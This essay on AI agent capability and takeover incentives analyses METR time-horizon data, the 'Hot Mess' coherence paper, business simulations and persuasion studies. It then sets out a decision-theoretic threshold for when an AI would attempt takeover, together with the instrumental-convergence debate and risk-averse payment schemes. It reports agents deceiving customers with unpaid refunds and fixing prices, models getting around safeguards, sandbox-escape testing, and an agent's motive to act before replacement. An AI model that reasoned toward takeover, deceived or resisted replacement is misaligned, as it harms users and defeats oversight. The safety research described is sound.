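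In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's data give lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam argues that this gap is growing, and he thinks it discredits METR's famous chart.

Part of that gap comes from how it is measured. METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an insider might be up to ten times faster. Tasks that nobody could do also make the 80% threshold harder to reach. If 15% of requests were impossible or hopelessly vague, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure for this, though the right adjustment is uncertain. Even with a generous allowance for both effects, agents do much worse at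 real work than at tests, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Success also depends heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. Researchers at OpenAI still value the agents highly. When asked what they would give up to keep them for three months, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power.

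Success at many short tasks can advance a very large goal, as long as people connect the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

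### Work that needs judgment

Agents do worst on tasks whose results are hard to check. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's staff could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the work of Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

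Training methods probably explain much of this. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests much more easily than whether a research question is a good one. GPT-6.2 Astra may be an extreme case. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. A rising test score can therefore reflect a general ability to achieve goals or only skill at goals that someone knows how to score.

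One experiment falls between the two kinds of work, because the result is a number but nobody knows how to improve it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to beat an already excellent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. People spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, so beyond a few thousand dollars human researchers were still the better investment. The more capable models succeeded where weaker ones failed, but by a small margin, and the project's maintainer thought many of their ideas weren't very original.

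### Do more capable systems fall apart?

A long plan gives an agent more chances to work against itself. In a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, meaning that a single goal explains less of what they do. Such a superintelligence would be badly suited to takeover. His evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. But people know far more about the contradictions of a famous person than about those of an ant, so the survey was only preliminary evidence.

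Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on AI systems. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose mistakes are entirely inconsistent. The researchers tested models on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, coding tasks, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

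The clearest result was that models' errors became less consistent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. The difficulty of long tasks doesn't fully explain this, because even among attempts at the same question, longer ones had less consistent errors, although they were about as accurate. The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, as if they had learned what the target was sooner than how to keep moving towards it. The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of the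 wrong goal.

A post on LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper's summary emphasised the settings in which larger models were less coherent and played down those in which they were more so. The measure itself also needs careful reading. Take a single test that a model passes with probability p. Its average squared error is 1 − p, of which p × (1 − p) is variance, so

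error-incoherence = p × (1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

A model that passes the test 10% of the time has an error-incoherence score of 0.1, and one that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9. The second model scores as far more "incoherent" even though it is far more reliable, because its few failures are lapses. Error-incoherence can therefore rise as success rises. This doesn't explain the result about length, since models usually pass long tasks less often, which would lower the score. A low score isn't evidence of a hidden goal, because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge will also be wrong in the same way every time.

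Inconsistent errors are, in theory, easier to fix than consistent ones, because averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers. If variance makes up 80% of the error, averaging 16 answers removes three quarters of the total error and lowers error-incoherence from 80% to 20%. Agents acting in the world often can't average their actions, such as sending a threatening email, but they can check a plan repeatedly before acting on it.

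The hot mess idea has not held up so far as an objection to the link between capability and success. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, and the experiments used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which later systems have far surpassed on long tasks. The idea still gives a reason to expect long plans to fail in ways that nobody, including the agent, foresaw.

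### Whether models know what they can do

In the model of capability and difficulty from the discussion of overreach, able agents failed only if they overrated themselves. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), by Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut, tested whether language models overrate themselves by asking them how likely they were to succeed at a task and comparing the answers with what happened. Every model was overconfident, though most could predict to some extent which tasks they would pass. Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting this, except in the Claude family. On tasks with many steps, several models became more overconfident as they went along.

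The study also let models accept or decline tasks that carried a penalty for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their beliefs, so their bad decisions came from bad estimates. Only some models corrected themselves after failing a few times.

More recently, however, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude Fable 5.2 is badly underconfident when it guesses who wrote a text. When it is at least 25% confident, it is right 87% of the time. Guessing authors is one narrow skill, so this can't show that overconfidence has gone away, but calibration evidently varies by task as well as by model. An agent that underrates itself would pass up goals it could achieve, and the people watching it might underrate it too.

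### Mathematics

Some of the most ambitious goals AI systems have achieved are in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). One agent would have needed about a century of unbroken work to match those hours.

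The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. If Buckmaster is right about OpenAI, its agents achieved less on their own, but their work is still evidence that AI can help to reach such aims.

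Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. A fifth of the AI results on the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not succeeding only on conjectures that a clever search could refute.

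In mathematics, greater capability has clearly brought success at larger aims, but the setting is about as favourable as one could design. A failed proof uses only computing time, and the checker rejects it. If 10,000 independent attempts each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be more than 99.99%. A proof also needs nobody's consent, and no opponent is trying to make the theorem false. The list of solved problems leaves out the failures, so it doesn't show how often the agents succeeded.

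### Running a business

A business has no such checker, and its suppliers and customers have their own goals. Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, has an AI agent run a simulated vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. In the first version, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average, while a human player finished with $844. But even the best models failed badly in some runs, for instance when an agent misread a delivery date and then began writing irrelevant emails.

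The second version lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 three months later. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Opus 4.6, the more capable agent, earned more partly by promising refunds that it never sent, and it arranged to fix prices in a version with competitors.

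In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop with real money in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800, as the model gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and sold metal cubes below cost. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, and the business expanded to other cities. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent look up costs before quoting a price. But a copy of the shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom lost money after reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock. More capable models and better tools and procedures had all helped, but they weren't enough to protect the agent from people trying to exploit it.

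The AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, gives AI agents broader goals. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat while the public watches. In the first experiment, in spring 2025, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity in a month. Later agents organised an event in a San Francisco park that about 20 people attended. These are modest results for goals that a competent volunteer could manage, and the agents wasted a lot of time on documents and web forms. Much stronger models have appeared since all of these trials, so the totals are less informative than the trend, which is that newer models did better in both business trials.

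### Persuading people and predicting events

Influence over people is closer to what takeover would require. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Donating costs money, but many donors are glad to have given, so the result counts against the prediction but does not refute it.

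Chatbots can be much less persuasive when they try to influence people covertly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Yamil Velez, Vladimir Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

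These results suggest that AI persuades by giving people arguments to think about, which works best when they are paying attention. That makes slow, secret manipulation of a whole population seem much less likely to work than Bostrom's account of social manipulation implies. The results are less reassuring about a system that argues openly, or about one that needs to convince only a few officials. Participants also had no rival AI arguing the other side, whereas people in a real political contest surely would.

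The other half of strategy is predicting events, as far as chaos allows. The Forecasting Research Institute used its ForecastBench test to compare AI models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The test scores each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In October 2025 the superforecasters averaged 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, averaged 0.101. A forecaster would get roughly those scores by always giving 72% and 68%, respectively, to whatever happened. Newer models had been steadily closing the gap, and the institute projected from the trend that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so they may well have caught up. Matching the best human forecasters would still fall far short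 of the foresight that some takeover scenarios assume.

### Opponents, scarce resources and costly mistakes

METR's researchers listed several ways in which their original tasks differ from real ones, and the critic Nathan Witkin thinks these differences make the chart almost worthless. His *Against the METR graph* points out that a computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Witkin goes too far, since progress on METR's tasks went along with progress on OpenAI's real ones, but a takeover attempt would have every feature that METR's tasks lack.

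No published trial has put a highly capable AI system against well-equipped people who know its goal and have months to stop it. The other evidence covers some of these conditions separately. The shop in Project Vend had limited money and customers who tried to cheat it, but nobody tried to shut it down for good. Hackenburg's canvassing study involved real people and real money, but a donor who said no had no further reason to resist. In each case more capable systems have tended to do better, and the gains have been largest where the result is easy to check and failure has minor consequences.

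Researchers can test parts of such a contest safely. Anthropic's Siren test tempts agents in various ways to escape from 26 sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run them. An agent that escaped from most of them would show that it could break through a barrier built in advance, but not that it could stay free once people noticed and began to cut off its computers, money and accounts.

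## When an ambitious aim is worth attempting

An AI system that could escape from its sandbox and stay free might still have no reason to try. Its capability affects whether an attempt would succeed, but whether it tries also depends on its goals: what it would gain by succeeding, what it would lose by failing, and how well it would do by carrying on with its work.

### The attempt threshold

Suppose an agent has to choose between attempting a takeover and cooperating with people. Let S be how much it values a successful takeover, F how much it values a failed one, C how much it values cooperating, and p the chance of success. If it wants the best result on average, it should make the attempt when

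p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

As long as the agent prefers success to failure, this is the same as

p > (C − F) / (S − F)

An agent that values resources without limit might value a successful takeover at 100, cooperation at 1, and a failed takeover, after which people would shut it down, at 0. It should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 1%. Another agent might want only a steady supply of electricity for one computer. It values success at 1, failure at 0, and cooperation at 0.9, since people will probably keep paying the bill. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If both agents were equally capable and had a 5% chance of success, only the first would try.

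The threshold also depends on how bad failure would be. If the agent with unlimited wants valued a failed attempt at −100, its threshold would rise from 1% to just over 50%.

A modest goal doesn't remove the danger from a system that keeps getting more capable. The agent that wants electricity should also attempt a takeover once its chance of success passes 90%. For it never to have a reason to try, however capable it became, cooperation would have to be at least as good for it as a successful takeover, for instance because people could guarantee the supply.

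### Carlsmith's account of the incentives

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that agents that plan strategically will by default have reasons to gain power, because power helps with almost any objective. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. A year later, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

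In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith admits that he had left this reasoning too vague. A system may have some reason to seek power and much stronger reasons not to. He therefore compares the system's best "rogue" option, meaning its best plan for gaining power in ways nobody intended, with the best option that isn't rogue. The choice depends on the chance of success and on four features of what the system wants:

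- how satisfied it is with the best alternative to going rogue
- how much it values the power it would win
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying
- how much it dislikes failing.

In the threshold formula, C is satisfaction with the alternative. The value of the power raises S, dislike of the methods lowers S, and dislike of failure lowers F.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 10 to her after allowing for guilt and life on the run, getting caught is worth −10, and keeping her present job is worth 3. The theft is then worth attempting only if her chance of success is above 65%, so she doesn't try it. If she were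 miserable at work and valued the job at −2, the threshold would fall to 40% and she would try it.

The comparison arises only for a system that makes plans and acts on them, notices that a rogue plan exists, and cares about results far enough ahead to use the power it gains. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from stolen computing power, but it wouldn't have time to steal it. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet these conditions because companies want AI that can run a business or carry out a week-long project.

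He suggests that much of the older literature could skip the comparison because it described a system that could take over the world very easily. Such a system needn't worry about failing, and it would have so many routes to power that it could probably find one it didn't object to. Even a slight preference for ruling the world would then be enough for it to try. Greater capability can therefore lead a system to attempt a takeover without any change in what it wants.

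Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the first superintelligence would be in this position if AI progress were extremely fast, but he doesn't take it for granted. Other systems almost as capable would already exist, and people would be using some of them to guard it. But those guarding systems might join the superintelligence or go rogue separately.

People can use the same framework to prevent takeover attempts, by shaping a system's goals and restricting what it can do. Carlsmith points out that societies use both methods against crime, by teaching children that theft is wrong and by making it difficult. Neither method has to work perfectly if together they keep the chance of success below the threshold.

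### How many goals favour taking over the world

Grace doubts that many of the goals AI systems are likely to have would favour a takeover. Some goals are easy to satisfy, and others concern only the near future. For example, a person who cares most about winning the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Grace adds that people often plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead, so companies may have little reason to train systems with very long-term goals.

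Grace also questions whether AI systems will pursue their goals so relentlessly. A simple thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees. A cleverer one might open and close the windows, and one that maximised its chances of success might upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire. No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are too hard. Grace thinks customers may prefer systems that stop well short of maximising, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

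Recent agents have weakened part of this argument. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had only the modest, short-term goal of doing well on a test, and they still found a route that nobody had intended. But they did nothing on the scale of building a mining empire, so the incident also fits Grace's view that a system can push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it.

### Is power useful for almost any goal?

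Bostrom argues that we can expect AI systems to seek power even if we don't know their goals. He claims that resources, survival and better technology help with so many goals that most intelligent agents will pursue them. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis, and several now dispute it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to have to what an agent would rationally pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. A superintelligence that only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first.

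Gallow tests the thesis formally by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. For any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But when there are more than two, or when one choice leads to others, Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance, to keep the desires it already has, and to choose paths that leave more choices open.

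A simple case shows the bias towards keeping choices open. Suppose Sia can take one of ten prizes, which appear one per day, and the game ends when it takes one. If its desires are random, there is a 10% chance that it likes the first prize best, so there is a 90% chance that it passes that prize up. This resembles Turner and colleagues' earlier result that POWER rises with the number of options. But Gallow shows that keeping choices open can conflict with staying alive. If surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another choice and refusing to play ends the game, Sia will tend to play. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false". *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes one of the biases that Gallow accepts, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its own goals.

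Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), reviewing the wider debate in *Artificial Intelligence*, object that the goals that matter are those future systems will actually have, which developers' intentions and training methods will shape. Random desires are a very odd model of those goals. Sia is as likely to want never to touch money as to want to be rich. Nobody would train a system to want the first, but companies would train one to raise profits or cure diseases, and money helps with both. Gallow's results therefore show that we can't predict power-seeking without knowing something about a system's goals, but they give little reassurance about the goals developers are likely to choose.

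In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He finds that different agents often want different kinds of power. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants the power to prevent the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the few it likes. But absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises its average result. Most such agents would also want nearly absolute power, unless their prospects were already very good or they stood to lose a great deal by seeking it. Where many rivals compete and none can hope for that much power, Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts little.

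Even an agent that pursues some power might stop well before catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that he would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on AI systems caring so little about such things that they would disempower humanity, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that training will produce systems like that. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

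This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean, but much weaker evidence about how a system would behave with real power, because a system with bad goals would have every reason to give the same answer. Thorstad is right that the argument needs a premise about how strongly a system cares about people. However, a lack of proof that training will go badly wrong is a poor reason to expect it to go well.

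A system might also decline to seek power by improving itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that most systems able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. As Bales and colleagues summarise his reasoning, a system may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, so improvement is a risk. This could slow an intelligence explosion that AI systems chose for themselves. It wouldn't stop companies from using AI to build better AI, and Salib accepts that people could create dangerous superintelligence without AI's help.

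### Making AI systems easier to satisfy

If a system's goals determine its threshold, developers could try to give it goals that keep the threshold high. The idea goes back at least to Salamon's talk for MIRI, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, which was based mostly on work by Carl Shulman. In the talk's example, a young AI could either attempt a takeover with an 80% chance of success or cooperate and receive a reward.

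The fullest version is *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill for the research group Forethought. They propose training AI systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before, and then paying the systems for their work. Their recommended formula is

value = 1 − e^(−0.01 × w)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. A wealth of $100 is worth about 0.63, $400 is worth about 0.98, and the whole universe is worth 1. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of taking over, and failure would leave it with nothing. The attempt is then worth 0.5. Suppose also that it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay. A promise of $394 is still enough, because $394 is worth about 0.981 to the system, and 0.51 × 0.981 comes to slightly more than 0.5. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day. If the system were certain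 to receive $800, its threshold for attempting a takeover would be about 99.97%. A system that valued each dollar equally would demand more than half the universe.

The figure of 0.01 leaves a lot of room for error. If it were 10,000 times smaller, the promise would have to be $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for the work of a superintelligence. But if it were 100 times larger, the system would be so cautious that it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than do honest work for a 51% chance of $394.

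Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that payment won't restrain a system that is more confident of winning than of being paid. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal that their own goals are bad or do research on making later systems safe. These deals might secure valuable help, but the most capable systems would still need some other safeguard.

Training might also not instil the right attitude to risk. Developers can realistically train systems only on small gambles, whereas a takeover would be an enormous one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on low-stakes gambles and then tested it on choices with astronomically high stakes. Before training, the model chose the safe option, "Cooperate", 2.45% of the time. The two best training methods raised this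 to about 65% and 67%. That is a large change, but the model still failed to choose the safe option about a third of the time, which is too often for a strong safeguard, and the questions were hypothetical. A system that already had large aims might also pretend to be cautious until training was over.

Caution can itself be dangerous. A system that cared only about human welfare and dreaded very bad outcomes might try to end humanity to rule out a tiny chance of a hellish future. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining their method with a goal of simply maximising welfare, and prefer systems that follow instructions within firm limits. One commenter on LessWrong worried that a powerful, cautious system would take over to stop people from interfering with it. Thornley and MacAskill reply that slightly higher pay would outweigh this motive, as long as the system thinks it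 is more likely to be paid than to succeed in taking over.

### Does ambition grow with capability?

A system can start to act more ambitiously while its goals stay the same. If its threshold for attempting a takeover is a 1% chance of success, it will not attempt one at 0.5% but will at 2%. People watching might think its values had changed, even though only its chance of success had.

Gallow rejects a common version of this argument, according to which superintelligent agents will seek more power because power costs them less. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't say what is costly for a system without knowing its desires. That is true of some costs but not all. Gallow's own reasons for not trying to become a billionaire were the time it would take and the likelihood of failure, and a system that worked much faster and more skilfully would need less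 time and be less likely to fail, whatever it wanted.

Training may also give systems longer-term goals. Developers reward systems for completing longer projects, which requires systems to keep working towards distant results. Carlsmith observes that many useful tasks are short, but some, such as helping a company grow over the next five years, require longer plans. A system could acquire even longer-term goals by accident, for instance by interpreting an instruction to be harmless as a duty to prevent harm in the distant future.

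Finally, people assign larger tasks to systems that have done well at smaller ones, and power is more useful for larger tasks. An agent that has to fix a bug by the evening has little use for a stolen data centre, but an agent that has to make a company the leader in its industry could use one for years. Documents that AI developers published in 2026 describe models going beyond their assigned tasks, sometimes by getting around safeguards. In most of these cases, the models used excessive means towards modest ends. This is poor evidence that they sought power for its own sake, but it suggests that a model may go too far even when its task is limited.

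Greater capability can also make an ambitious aim less worth attempting. People give a useful system more of what it needs, which makes cooperation more attractive and raises the threshold for attempting the aim. This effect is strongest when people can largely satisfy the system's goals. For an agent that wants unlimited resources, even a generous share is worth little compared with everything.

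### Early failures as warnings

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that a system attempting a takeover is rational and reasonably well calibrated. An overconfident system would overestimate its chance of success and so make its attempt too early. The table shows the true chance of success at which an agent would first make an attempt, both when it judges its odds correctly and when it thinks they are ten times better than they are.

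| Threshold | True chance when a well-calibrated agent starts | True chance when an overconfident agent starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% |

Agents that are overconfident and hard to satisfy would thus try earliest and with the least chance of success. Patient, well-calibrated agents would be the most worrying, because the first attempt anyone saw them make might well succeed.

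Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent expects to be around later. Suppose the agent that values success at 100 and failure at 0 expects a 60% chance of success next year, but also a 50% chance that its developers will have replaced it by then. Waiting is worth about 30 to it, so it should act now only if its present chance of success is above about 30%. If it were sure that its developers would replace it tomorrow, its threshold would fall back to 1%. Developers who replace their models every few months may therefore provoke premature attempts that are likely to fail.

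People disagree about whether that would be good. In the LessWrong comments on *Risk-Averse AIs*, one critic suggests that people might be better off with systems that take risks, because a hopeless takeover attempt would alert everyone and do little harm. Cautious systems might do nothing suspicious until they, or their successors, could win. A defender answers that even a 1% chance of losing control is a big risk to take for a warning. An attempt would also have to get quite far before it convinced anyone, and attempts that get far are the most likely to succeed.

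The defender also doubts that people would respond. People might say that AI systems sometimes do strange things, that one company made a mistake, or that alarmists invented the story. The news might never leave the laboratory, and a clever system could make a failed attempt look like a misguided effort to help.

Forethought gives another answer to a reader who feared that cautious systems would remove these warnings. Developers could pay a system to provide compelling evidence that it, or another system, had bad goals. On LessWrong, the defender describes a simple test in which someone gives a system money, tells it to donate the money to a particular charity, and promises that it will face no consequences if it disobeys. A cautious system with other goals should spend the money on those goals instead, and anyone with access to the system could repeat the test.

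The critic thinks people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a paid confession. That seems right, at least for an unmistakable attempt. The critic also warns that companies might respond to confessions by retraining their models until the confessions stopped, which could make the models better at hiding their goals. The same could happen after a failed attempt if developers removed the visible behaviour but not the motive.

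Smaller failures have already had some effect. Amodei referred to the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 when he argued for slowing AI development, and he took it seriously even though nobody had come close to losing control of the world. But he was already worried about AI, and a warning has to persuade people who aren't. It also has to come while they can still act, and how long they have depends on how soon the next system is capable enough to succeed.
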